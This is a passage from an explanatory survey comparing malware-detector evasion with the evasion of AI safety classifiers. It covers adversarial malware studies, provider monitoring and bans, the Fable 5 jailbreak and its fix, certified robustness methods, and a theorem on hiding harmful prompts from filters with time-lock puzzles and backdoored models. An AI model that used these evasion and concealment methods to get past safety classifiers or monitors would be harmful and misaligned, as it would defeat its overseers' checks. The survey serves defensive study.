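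Collecting the answers took an average of 66.5 queries and 1.9 seconds per malicious file, and the study used about 120,600 such files. If those averages apply to each product separately, the researchers made about 8 million queries per product, roughly six times the estimate for MalGAN, in less than three days of computing.

Yang and colleagues then altered test malware in the places the network had predicted. The table compares the results with those of two general-purpose evasion tools, GAMMA and MalGuise, which received the imitations' verdicts but not the predicted places. The last column comes from a separate check on 48 files.

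| Method | Evasion rate, lowest to highest product | Average evasion rate | Average change relative to file size | Files that still worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAMMA | 2–36% | 9.43% | 345% | 44 of 48 |
| MalGuise | 5–55% | 20.87% | 11% | 39 of 48 |
| Changes in the predicted places | 75–92% | 83.78% | 3% | 44 of 48 |

GAMMA readily evaded two research detectors in its developers' tests, but success against a research detector is a poor guide to success against commercial products. After seven months of updates to seven of the products, the altered files' average evasion rate had fallen by only about 7 percentage points.

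These results probably concern signatures more than learned detectors. In 93% of the malware samples, the verdict depended on fewer than 20 bytes, as expected when a detector matches a fixed pattern. A learned detector usually combines evidence from much more of the file. Yang and colleagues focused on samples whose verdicts depended on few bytes, and acknowledge that this may favour simpler detection rules. Their malware also came from existing collections, so antivirus companies had probably already written signatures for much of it.

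### The layers around a learned detector

Yang and colleagues describe real antivirus products as hybrids that may check a file against signatures, look up its reputation (what the company already knows about it) on the company's servers, and watch what the program does once it starts. The study tested only static scanning, so some of the files that evaded it might have been detected when they ran. But Yang and colleagues cite earlier work that found static checks provide most of the detection in commercial products.

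Private testing works less well against the layers that depend on the company's servers. If the attacker leaves the product connected, the company may receive information about the test files. If the attacker disconnects it, the test doesn't show how those layers would respond.

*Functionality-Preserving Black-Box Optimization of Adversarial Windows Malware* (Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues, 2021) tested how far an attack on one learned detector carries over to other products. Its attack, GAMMA, adds content from harmless programs to malware. GAMMA searches for additions that lower the detector's score, penalises large additions and stops after a set number of queries. It needed few queries to evade the research detectors, even when they returned only labels.

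Demetrio and colleagues optimised 200 malicious files to evade a decision-tree detector, then submitted them to the 70 antivirus products on VirusTotal. On average, a file evaded 12 products that had detected the original. Files with 50 KB of random data added instead evaded nearly 6, so about half of the effect needed no optimisation. Detection fell sharply for several of nine leading products, perhaps because they use learned static detectors as a first layer. The researchers say the attack would not work against a detector that observes the running program, because the additions do not change the program's behaviour.

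In 2019, two researchers from the security company Skylight Cyber found that adding a fixed list of text strings to a malicious file could change its score in CylancePROTECT, a commercial product that relied heavily on machine learning. According to TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, this worked on all of the top ten malware programs for May 2019 and close to 90% of a larger sample of 384. The strings evidently counted as signs of harmless software, like the features with negative weights in the toy detector.

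BlackBerry Cylance (2019) replied that this was not a universal bypass, because it defeated only one anti-malware component in certain circumstances. The company checked files for manipulation, changed the model to detect when a few features had too much influence, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. CERT/CC, which coordinates responses to software vulnerabilities, expected these changes to stop the published strings from working and make similar attacks harder to find. It did not expect an easy solution to the broader weakness in machine learning.

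### What criminals are known to use

Criminals may rarely need such methods. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, point to plenty of evidence that real attackers use simple tactics against systems with learned components.

Packing, a long-established evasion tactic, does not reliably fool learned detectors. Demetrio and colleagues packed 1,000 malicious and 1,000 harmless programs with a common tool. Packing barely changed the malware's scores but raised those of the harmless programs. The detectors had apparently learned to treat packing as a sign of malware.

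Language models have since made it easier to rewrite malware repeatedly. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an espionage group that used AI agents to check whether security products detected its malware. When a product did, the agents modified and rebuilt the malware until it was no longer detected. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that Anthropic links the group to Midnight Blizzard, which the US government has connected to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

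Like the academic attacks, the group's method repeatedly tests and alters a file. Anthropic does not mention a trained generator or a gradient search, and a language model that can edit code may make both unnecessary. Anthropic warns that capable attackers can now, at least in theory, evade new detections faster than defenders can release them, but it gives no evasion rates. The case is good evidence that some attackers automate evasion, but it is weak evidence of how many do, because Anthropic chose its cases for being unusual.

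### Attempts that reach the provider

An attacker cannot install a private copy of Anthropic's classifiers. One of them uses Claude's internal activations, which outsiders cannot see and which Anthropic argues are much harder to manipulate than the model's output. Secrecy alone does not prevent evasion, since Davies and colleagues' automated attack got past Constitutional Classifiers with only black-box access.

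Running the classifier on its own servers also lets the company compare attempts. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who tries hundreds of slightly different versions of the same prompt until one gets through. Hundreds of variations together look suspicious, even if each one may look unremarkable alone. Demetrio and colleagues suggested defending malware detectors in a similar way, by looking for related queries from the same source. This defence can work only if the queries reach the defender, so it would miss most of the preparation for an attack such as the query-free GAN.

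The company also has to store the attempts long enough to compare them. Some business customers have zero data retention, which means the provider does not keep their prompts or the model's answers after processing. OpenAI explains in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that its existing safety systems for these customers evaluate each interaction separately. A classifier can therefore screen every attempt without anyone noticing that the attempts belong together.

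In June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30 days of data retention for its most capable models. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes a risk report in which Anthropic expected the rule to be unpopular and possibly bad for business, but considered it essential for detecting attacks that span several requests.

Both companies have since looked for ways to monitor such patterns without holding customers' data themselves. In August, OpenAI previewed a system meant to detect repeated probing and coordination between accounts. Software analyses the content, and OpenAI's staff see only the type and severity of a suspected problem. In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, Anthropic announced a system that can store the data in the customer's own cloud account and sends alerts to the customer.

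Sending alerts to the customer should help against stolen passwords and dishonest employees, but it would help much less if the customer were the attacker. Anthropic restored zero retention for eligible customers until the new system is ready, which presumably leaves a temporary gap in monitoring across their requests.

### Warnings and bans

A provider can also act against the person making the attempts. If an organisation repeatedly sends high-risk requests to GPT-5, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, the organisation loses access to the model. OpenAI may also delay a suspicious user's answer while it runs further checks.

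Many users reach a model through another company's app. If the app gives each user a stable identifier, OpenAI can block a single user. Without identifiers, suspicious cybersecurity activity can lead OpenAI to cut off the whole organisation's access, according to its *Cybersecurity checks*. In its description of community safety, OpenAI says that when it bans someone, it may also close their other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones.

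A ban is only as effective as the barrier to opening another account. Suppose each attempt has an independent 3% chance of getting past a classifier, and the provider closes an account after ten flagged attempts. The chance that one account gets something through is

1 − (1 − 0.03)^10,

or about 26%. The attacker would need about four accounts on average, which is little trouble if accounts are free and anonymous. It is a much larger obstacle if each account requires a verified identity.

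Anthropic (2026) banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, up from 1.45 million in the previous six months. These figures include all violations, even use from unsupported regions, so they don't show how many people attacked the safeguards. An Anthropic analysis of cyber misuse drew on only 832 banned accounts from one year. Anthropic also bans some people by mistake. It received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026 and reversed 42,000 bans.

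Attackers can also use someone else's account. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* describes criminals who stole a victim's key to an AI service and used it for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. Closing that account would also cut off the victim, and the criminals could continue with another stolen key.

### What a flagged user sees

Antivirus products and AI services both have to tell users when they block something, which also helps attackers. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the model's classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to train a competing model on its answers. If a classifier flagged a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead, and the user received a notice.

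Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains that the answer carries a label naming the model that wrote it. The user can edit the message and try Fable 5 again. An attacker therefore learns whether each attempt passed but does not see a score. MalGAN's attacker received the same information. The classifiers also check files and search results that the model reads, so they may flag material the user did not type.

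Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before the model produces any output, to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. It does this for biology, attempts to copy the model and some AI development tasks, the areas where it has the fewest false alarms. An attacker who relies on hundreds of variations therefore pays for the failures, as do legitimate users whose requests the classifiers flag by mistake.

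Routing a request to another model makes a false alarm less harmful, because the user still gets an answer. The operator can therefore set a lower threshold, which is harder to evade. Anthropic reported that fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions involved a switch to another model. That could still be far more than the 0.05% of traffic that its 2026 classifier system had refused, although the first figure counts sessions and the second counts exchanges. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the company was deliberately cautious at launch and expected the system to redirect some legitimate scientific and security work.

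### How quickly a fix reaches users

A provider can update a classifier on its own servers without waiting for customers to install anything. BlackBerry Cylance could do this for part of its product in 2019. It corrected the scoring on its servers first, and the fix for customers' computers was due to follow within days.

An attacker who controls a victim's computer can also block updates. Some of the malware that Anthropic attributes to the espionage group froze security updates on infected machines so they would not receive new detection signatures. A user of an AI service has no comparable way to keep an old classifier in place.

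Updates to AI services do not always reach everyone at once. When Anthropic changed Fable 5's biology classifier on 6 August 2026, the new version went first to the company's own apps and developer platform. Customers who used the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft were to receive it later.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a fix in detail. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one. On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government responded with export controls. Anthropic could not check users' nationality immediately, so it suspended the model for everyone.

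By 30 June, Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding. The 18 days included discussions with the government, so Anthropic could perhaps have released a fix sooner. The 99% figure applies to one known technique. Like the retrained forest's detection of old MalGAN samples, it is little evidence about new ones.

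Anthropic considered the bypass minor. Its classifiers deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless, so that an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary does not immediately reach dangerous material. Anthropic said the Amazon technique reached only this safety margin. Every other model it tested, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

### Classifiers and models that anyone can download

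Releasing a safety classifier's weights removes most of these advantages. Anyone can download *HaloGuard 1.0*, run it without limit and study its failures in private. Attackers also get the weights, which most antivirus vendors do not release, so they can use gradients to search for evasions. A company that retrains the classifier or changes its threshold may block some of these evasions, but others may still work against its version.

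HaloGuard's developers say they continuously test and harden the classifier against new attacks. Each company that uses it would still have to install the improved version, and an attacker could download that version too. Developers who publish a classifier's weights should therefore make sure it can withstand an attacker trained specifically against it, as AutoRobust's models did in their final test. Publishing the weights also helps defenders, because outside researchers can look for weaknesses without the developer's permission.

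Some systems combine private and public parts. Gmail's malware filter runs on Google's servers and uses a learned model called Magika to identify a file's type and send it to a suitable specialised classifier. Google has published Magika, so an attacker can study it offline. If Magika misidentifies a malicious file, the file may go to a classifier poorly suited to it. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) examines how attacks on Magika can weaken or bypass the whole filter.

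If the guarded model has open weights, an attacker may not have to evade a classifier, because whoever runs the model decides whether to screen its inputs and outputs. No provider can ban the user or add a classifier later, though the model may still refuse some requests because of its training. A safety classifier on a commercial service therefore mainly restricts access to abilities that freely available models lack.

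Anthropic has proposed a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks. A jailbreak counts as less severe if weaker models or other available tools already provide the same help. The rating also depends on how many different harmful tasks the jailbreak unlocks, how much work it takes to use, and how easily other people could find it.

### How much harm one success allows

An attacker can send one altered file to thousands of people at almost no extra cost. It will get past every installation with the same defences until the antivirus company obtains a copy and releases an update. Other products may still stop it, since Demetrio and colleagues' files evaded 12 of 70 products on average. Once a company has a signature for the file, the attacker needs a new version, but a trained generator such as GAPGAN can produce one in a fraction of a second.

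People can also share a universal jailbreak, but each use passes through the provider's servers. If the provider notices one use, it can change the classifier for all users. Anthropic thinks preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible, so it aims to make them take enough time and effort that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them on a large scale.

How well this works depends on how many answers the attacker needs. Suppose the provider has an independent 2% chance of noticing each successful use. An attacker who needs 200 answers for a long hacking campaign would have a 0.98^200, or about 2%, chance of getting them all unnoticed. An attacker who needs only ten would have about an 82% chance. Failed attempts before the first success would give the provider more chances to notice, but the provider cannot take back an answer the attacker has already read.

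## What can be proved about a filter

Tests against skilled attackers don't show what a better attacker could do. For some kinds of change, researchers can answer that question with a certificate, a proof that no change of a stated kind and size can alter a classifier's decision on a given input. Other proofs show that certain filters cannot exist. All these results depend on assumptions about what an attacker can change or how much computing a filter can do.

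A certificate guarantees that a verdict is stable, but a stable verdict can still be wrong. A filter that flags everything would have a perfect certificate, because no alteration could get an input past it. A certificate is therefore useful only if the filter can still tell harmful inputs from harmless ones.

### Monotonic classifiers

MalGAN's generator evades a detector by adding features that count as evidence of harmless software. A monotonic classifier allows no such evidence. If program x′ has every feature of program x, and perhaps more, then

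f(x′) ≥ f(x).

Adding features can raise the malicious score but never lower it, so an attack that only adds features must fail.

The toy detector from the account of MalGAN has weights of +2, +1.5, −1 and −1.5. Adding the two features with negative weights to a malicious program lowered its score from 3.5 to 1.0, below the threshold of 1.5. If those two weights are set to zero, the same additions leave the score at 3.5, and the detector still flags the program.

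The change also causes false alarms. A harmless program with the first and third features used to score 1 and pass, but now it scores 2 and gets flagged. The operator could raise the threshold to 2, but then a malicious program with only the first feature would also pass, because the detector has lost the information that separated the two programs.

Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, trained a version of MalConv without negative weights. They attacked it with full knowledge of its weights, adding bytes to 1,000 malicious files. The attack evaded the original MalConv for 95.4% of files and the new version for 0.6%. However, the new version detected only 88.8% of unaltered malware, compared with 97.2% for the original.

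In theory, the evasion rate should have been zero. But MalConv had learned to treat the value that pads short files as a slight sign of malware, probably because the malicious files in its training data were shorter on average. The added bytes replaced some of the padding and so removed a malicious feature, which the guarantee does not cover. A proof about a classifier holds only if the whole implementation meets the proof's assumptions. As a simple fix, Fleshman and colleagues suggest making the padding neutral.

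In *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (2024), Gibert, Le and colleagues could not reproduce these results. They found no public code or weights for the original experiment. A version released for a competition was faulty because its output layer compared a malicious score with a harmless one, so an attacker could still evade detection by adding content that raised the harmless score.

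### Choosing features that attackers can change in only one direction

Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, looked for features that an attacker can easily change in one direction but not the other. For example, anyone can remove a digital signature from a program, but a malware author would struggle to get one from Microsoft. They therefore used the absence of a trusted signature as a feature, which an attacker can add but not remove. They dropped features that are easy to change both ways, such as the internet addresses a program contacts, and kept 8 of 13 feature categories.

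The table shows how much monotonicity reduced these detectors' performance when nobody was attacking them. It also includes MalSets, the Android detector that Herzog and colleagues built, and the spam filters that Fleshman and colleagues tested.

| Detector | Measure | Ordinary version | Monotonic version |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | Accuracy | 94.1% | 89.4% |
| Detector using short byte sequences | Accuracy | 95.5% | 91.1% |
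| Windows decision trees | Detection rate at about 1% false positives | 74.6% | 61.9% |
| MalSets | F1 score | 48.1 | 38.4 |
| Spam filter, 2006 emails | Accuracy | 96.5% | 82.6% |
| Spam filter, 2007 emails | Accuracy | 99.7% | 93.6% |

Part of the drop for the Windows decision trees came from discarding features, so it overstates the effect of monotonicity alone. Incer and colleagues recovered most of the loss by running both versions and flagging a program if either did. The combination detected 73% of malware at a false positive rate of about 1%. The monotonic detector caught 56% on its own, and no permitted change can hide those programs, but this guarantee doesn't cover the other 17 percentage points. The 56% is lower than the 61.9% in the table because false positives from both detectors count toward the same limit.

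In late 2018, Microsoft added monotonic models to its Defender antivirus service, where they run on the company's servers alongside ordinary models. The monotonic models detect less malware overall, but Microsoft reports that on about 200,000 devices a month, one of them blocks malware that no other model catches. The company gives no false positive rate for them.

Microsoft also describes malware with valid signing certificates, which criminals had obtained by impersonating real businesses. Incer and colleagues relied only on well-known signers that had never signed malware in their data, so these cases do not directly contradict their assumption. But the cases show that attackers' abilities change, and a proof based on an outdated list of those abilities gives no guarantee against current attackers.

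Monotonic detectors lose accuracy because they must give a harmless app at least as high a score as any malware whose features the app also contains. With the usual list of 10,000 features, 32% of the malware samples in Herzog and colleagues' data apparently shared all their features with at least one harmless app. The share fell to 3% when the detector used every available feature, so more detailed inputs can reduce the loss of accuracy.

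Whether MalSets is worth using depends on how much malware attackers actually alter. When Herzog and colleagues simulated an attacker who altered every malicious app, and the altered apps entered retraining, the ordinary version's F1 score fell from 48.1 to between 30.3 and 36.7, while MalSets stayed at 38.4. If attackers altered only a small share of the malware, the ordinary version would probably do better.

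### Guarantees for a stated list of changes

Monotonicity gives no protection if an attacker can lower the features. The EMBER features include the share of each byte value in the file, and adding text lowers the share of every value that the text does not contain. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, ran eight attacks on 200 malicious files. Monotonic decision trees trained on EMBER features withstood all eight attacks for 73.5% of the files, compared with 75.0% for ordinary trees.

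The next test used 40 hand-picked features that are hard for an attacker to lower. Monotonic trees now withstood every attack, and ordinary trees withstood 99.0% of them. The monotonic trees were much worse at detection, with an AUROC of 76.2% compared with 92.3% for the ordinary trees. Most of the practical protection therefore came from the choice of features, although only the monotonic version comes with a proof.

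Gimenez and colleagues also prove that every robust detector is monotonic once its features are suitably processed. They start from a list of changes that the attacker can make, and call a detector robust if none of those changes can turn a malicious verdict into a harmless one. The processed features must be ones that the permitted changes never lower. A trivial choice is to use the detector's own verdict as the only feature, with 1 for malicious and 0 for harmless, since by assumption no permitted change turns a 1 into a 0. The theorem therefore describes the form that a robust detector can take but does not help anyone find one.

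Useful processing is sometimes easy to find. If an attacker can replace one system function with an equivalent one, a detector can use the sum of the two functions' counts, which the replacement doesn't change. Gimenez and colleagues built a detector that learns such combinations from examples of attacks. It withstood 96.0% of attacks, with an AUROC of 93.0%. Adversarial training withstood about 95%, with a higher AUROC of 97.6%. The learned detector has no certificate either, because an attacker may know a change that was missing from its examples.

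A weaker guarantee leaves the detector more freedom. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) requires only that malicious documents stay flagged after insertions or deletions in certain parts of the file, so harmless documents can still become less suspicious when they gain content. *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (2021) limits how far changes to easily altered features can lower a score. With a limit of 1.5 in the toy detector, the program that scored 3.5 could fall only to 2.0, still above the threshold.

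### Majority votes on parts of a file

Smoothing gives a different type of certificate. The detector classifies many partial copies of a file and takes the majority verdict. Gibert and colleagues cut each file into equal-length segments and have a neural network label each one separately.

Suppose a file has 100 segments and they vote 65 to 35 for malicious. An attacker who controls at most 10 segments can switch ten votes, which gives 55 to 45, so the verdict stands. In general, it stands if

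n_m ≥ n_b + 2Δ,

where n_m and n_b are the numbers of malicious and benign votes and Δ is the number of segments the attacker can alter. The factor of 2 appears because each switched vote leaves one side and joins the other. In this example Δ could be as high as 15, which gives a tie, and Gibert and colleagues count ties as malicious.

Overwriting p consecutive bytes affects at most p/z + 1 segments of z bytes each, with p/z rounded up. If segments are 500 bytes long, an attacker who overwrites 4,500 bytes in one place can affect at most 10 segments.

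To handle insertions, Gibert and colleagues first pad the parts of the file so that inserted content fills segments of its own. The inserted content then adds votes without changing the existing ones, and the condition becomes n_m ≥ n_b + Δ. The file in the example can withstand 30 added segments, but 31 segments copied from ordinary software could outvote the malicious ones. Those 31 segments would enlarge the file by less than a third, and some existing attacks add far more. A monotonic detector would withstand any amount of added content, but unlike the vote, it does not cover overwritten bytes.

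Gibert and colleagues report that segment voting resisted strong insertion attacks better than earlier smoothing methods. Segment voting should work less well on a short piece of malicious code inside a large harmless program, because most segments would look harmless.

### Random deletion

Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023), in *RS-Del*, make the partial copies by deleting each byte of the file with a fixed probability p. If an attacker overwrites r bytes, the change has no effect on a copy that has lost all r of them. This happens with probability p^r, so the attack can change at most a share 1 − p^r of the votes. If a share μ of the copies votes malicious, the majority survives as long as

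μ − (1 − p^r) ≥ 0.5.

With p = 0.99 and μ = 0.9, the certificate holds for up to 50 overwritten bytes. Huang and colleagues prove that the same limit applies to inserted and deleted bytes. They estimate μ from a sample of copies, so the certificate holds only with high probability.

To cover larger changes, the detector has to delete more of the file and recognise malware from what is left. Applied to MalConv, the method reached a certified accuracy of 91% for changes of up to 128 bytes. For 91% of test files, it gave the correct verdict and could certify that no change within that limit would alter it. Huang and colleagues describe the loss in accuracy as minor, while Gimenez and colleagues describe it as significant.

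A limit of 128 bytes is far too low to cover the attacks in earlier sections. Gibert and colleagues point out that modern attacks usually change thousands of bytes. It may still be hard to evade the detector with changes that large, but the proof does not cover them.

### A certificate without a loss of accuracy

In *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026) report almost no loss of accuracy on unaltered files. They divide a file's EMBER features into groups, make 50 copies with some groups blanked out and random noise added to some of the remaining features, and take a vote over the copies. Accuracy rose from 99.75% to 99.81% for decision trees and fell from 98.70% to 98.33% for MalConv, where they added noise to the network's internal representation of the bytes.

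The certificate is weak. In the paper's worked example, 90 of 100 copies vote malicious, and the guarantee covers changes to the feature list of total size up to about 0.23. Unless the features are rescaled, importing one more function would probably change at least one of them by 1, which is more than the guarantee covers. The formula for this limit comes from a method that adds noise to every number in the input. Giri and colleagues add noise to only some of the numbers, so it is doubtful that the proof applies to their method.

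Their tests also give little evidence that the smoothed detector resists evasion. After they rewrote the malware's code with a tool, the unprotected detector still caught 99.80% of it. Its detection rate fell to 94.77% only when they also changed the features at random, while the smoothed detector's stayed at 99.86%. Lucas and colleagues found that training on random changes gives little protection against changes an attacker chooses.

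### Why no virus detector can be perfect

In the 1980s, the computer scientist Fred Cohen proved that no program can detect every virus without error. If a perfect detector existed, someone could write a program that runs the detector on itself, then spreads if the detector labels it harmless and does not spread if the detector labels it a virus, so either label would be wrong.

Cohen's result rules out a detector that is right about all possible programs. It does not limit how rare mistakes can be on the programs people receive, and it allows a detector whose only mistakes are false alarms. A detector that catches 93% of malware with few false alarms is therefore still useful. The result does not conflict with certificates, because a certificate does not guarantee that the original verdict was correct.

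### Models that no fast prompt filter can guard

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove a limit on prompt filters that run much faster than the language model they guard. Their main theorem is that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there exist a model and a source of harmful prompts such that the model will act on the harmful prompts, but no such filter can distinguish them from the innocent ones.

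The proof assumes the existence of time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve, even with many computers. One well-known puzzle asks for

r^(2^t) mod n,

the remainder when r^(2^t) is divided by n, where n is the product of two secret prime numbers. Without the primes, the only known way to solve it is to square r again and again, t times in a row. Whoever made the puzzle knows the primes and can take a shortcut. If t is a billion and n has 2,048 binary digits, the shortcut takes a few thousand multiplications instead of a billion.

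In the proof, the attacker encrypts a harmful request using the puzzle's solution as the key, which produces digits that look random. A program that generates text chooses randomly between possible next words, and the attacker uses the encrypted digits to make those choices instead. The resulting prompt looks just like an innocent one. The model recovers the digits, solves the puzzle and follows the hidden request, but a filter that runs faster than the model does not have time to solve the puzzle.

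Such a filter flags both kinds of prompt at almost the same rate. If its operator lets it flag 0.1% of innocent prompts, it will catch only about 0.1% of harmful ones. Cohen's theorem does not rule out useful but imperfect detectors, whereas on these prompts a fast filter is hardly better than chance.

The theorem only shows that some models have this problem. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model in their proof is contrived, and ordinary models are not built to extract puzzles from word choices. But they argue that theoretical weaknesses have become real before. In 2016, for example, an attacker used a seemingly contrived flaw in a contract on the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum to steal more than $60 million. A milder form of the imbalance already exists, since capable models can understand some disguised requests that a weaker classifier misreads.

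Two further theorems cover slower, more powerful filters. If the model shares a secret key with the attacker, or publishes a key that the attacker can use, no filter with realistic computing power can recognise the harmful prompts. Both theorems again rest on standard cryptographic assumptions. They apply to a model that cooperates with the attacker, for instance because someone tampered with its training, not to an ordinary jailbreak.

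### Filters that rewrite prompts or read answers

A filter could also rewrite every prompt to try to destroy hidden messages. Ball and colleagues connect this defense to watermarking, which hides a mark in generated text. They show that if a watermark can survive a certain kind of edit, a harmful request can survive a filter that makes such edits. Nobody has yet built a watermark that provably survives every rewording, so their theorem does not rule out filters that rewrite prompts thoroughly.

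The theorem about output filters assumes that no efficient program can recognise the harm in an answer, even with more computing time than the model had. This could be true of a complex business plan whose damaging effects are hard to foresee. It does not fit a request for weapon instructions, because the puzzle in the proof is so hard that the user could not read the hidden content either. An output classifier can at least read any answer that is clear enough for the user to follow.

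The main theorem also does not apply to filters that are as capable as the model. Ball and colleagues object that anyone with such a filter could use it in place of the untrusted model, but a system that judges requests well may still be worse at answering them. Running such a filter on every request would take a lot of compute, though, and in a cascade the theorem would apply to the fast first stage, which could not pick out the hidden requests.

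The theorem also does not cover filters that read the model's activations, such as the probe in Anthropic's 2026 system. Once a model has decoded a hidden request, its activations presumably represent that request, and a probe might recognise it. Ball and colleagues conclude that safety requires access to a model's internals, but they do not prove that such access is enough.

### Whether text can have similar guarantees

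The malware certificates depend on a list of permitted changes, which is easier to write for programs because careless changes break a program. Text has no comparable list, because an attacker can replace every word of a request, translate it or spread it over several messages, and the guarded model may still understand it.

Even additions are harder to handle in text than in programs. Adding unused code doesn't change a program's behaviour, but adding a sentence can turn a dangerous request into a legitimate question about history or safety. A monotonic filter that flagged the original request would also have to flag the legitimate one. The spam filters in the table show that monotonicity can work for text. Adding four to seven words was enough to get every spam message past the ordinary filters. The monotonic versions stopped this attack completely, but they were 6 to 14 percentage points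 less accurate, and a spammer could still remove suspicious words.

Huang and colleagues' random deletion can be applied to any sequence, including the words of a prompt. Suppose a filter deletes 90% of the words in each copy of a prompt and still classifies 95% of the copies as harmful. By the formula above, changing any five words of the prompt would not change the verdict. But each copy of a 50-word prompt would have only about five words left, which is rarely enough to recognise a request. Changing five words can also make a harmful request harmless, and the guarantee means the filter would still flag it.

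A method called erase-and-check gives text filters a guarantee against added words. To cover up to 20 words added at the end of a prompt, the filter checks the full prompt and the 20 shorter versions made by deleting the last word, the last two words, and so on. It blocks the prompt if it flags any version. One of those versions is the original request, so the added words cannot hide a request that the filter would have flagged without them. The guarantee does not cover rewording. Checking 21 versions also raises the false positive rate. If each check had an independent false positive rate of 0.1%, the filter would block about 2.1% of harmless prompts.

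Some parts of an AI safeguard are easier to make monotonic than the part that reads text. Anthropic's 2025 output classifier is monotonic in one respect, because it acts on the highest harm score so far. But earlier text can still affect how it scores a harmful passage. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* (2018) applies a similar rule to a log of a program's actions, where new entries can only raise the malicious score. A monitor for AI agents could score their actions the same way, so that an agent could not offset a suspicious action by adding harmless ones.

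A provider could also apply the rule to accounts. Suppose the classifier has flagged 10 of a user's 100 requests. If the provider acts on the share of flagged requests, the user can lower it from 10% to 1% by sending 900 harmless ones. If the provider acts on the number of flagged requests, harmless ones make no difference. As with bans, the user could still start again with a new account.
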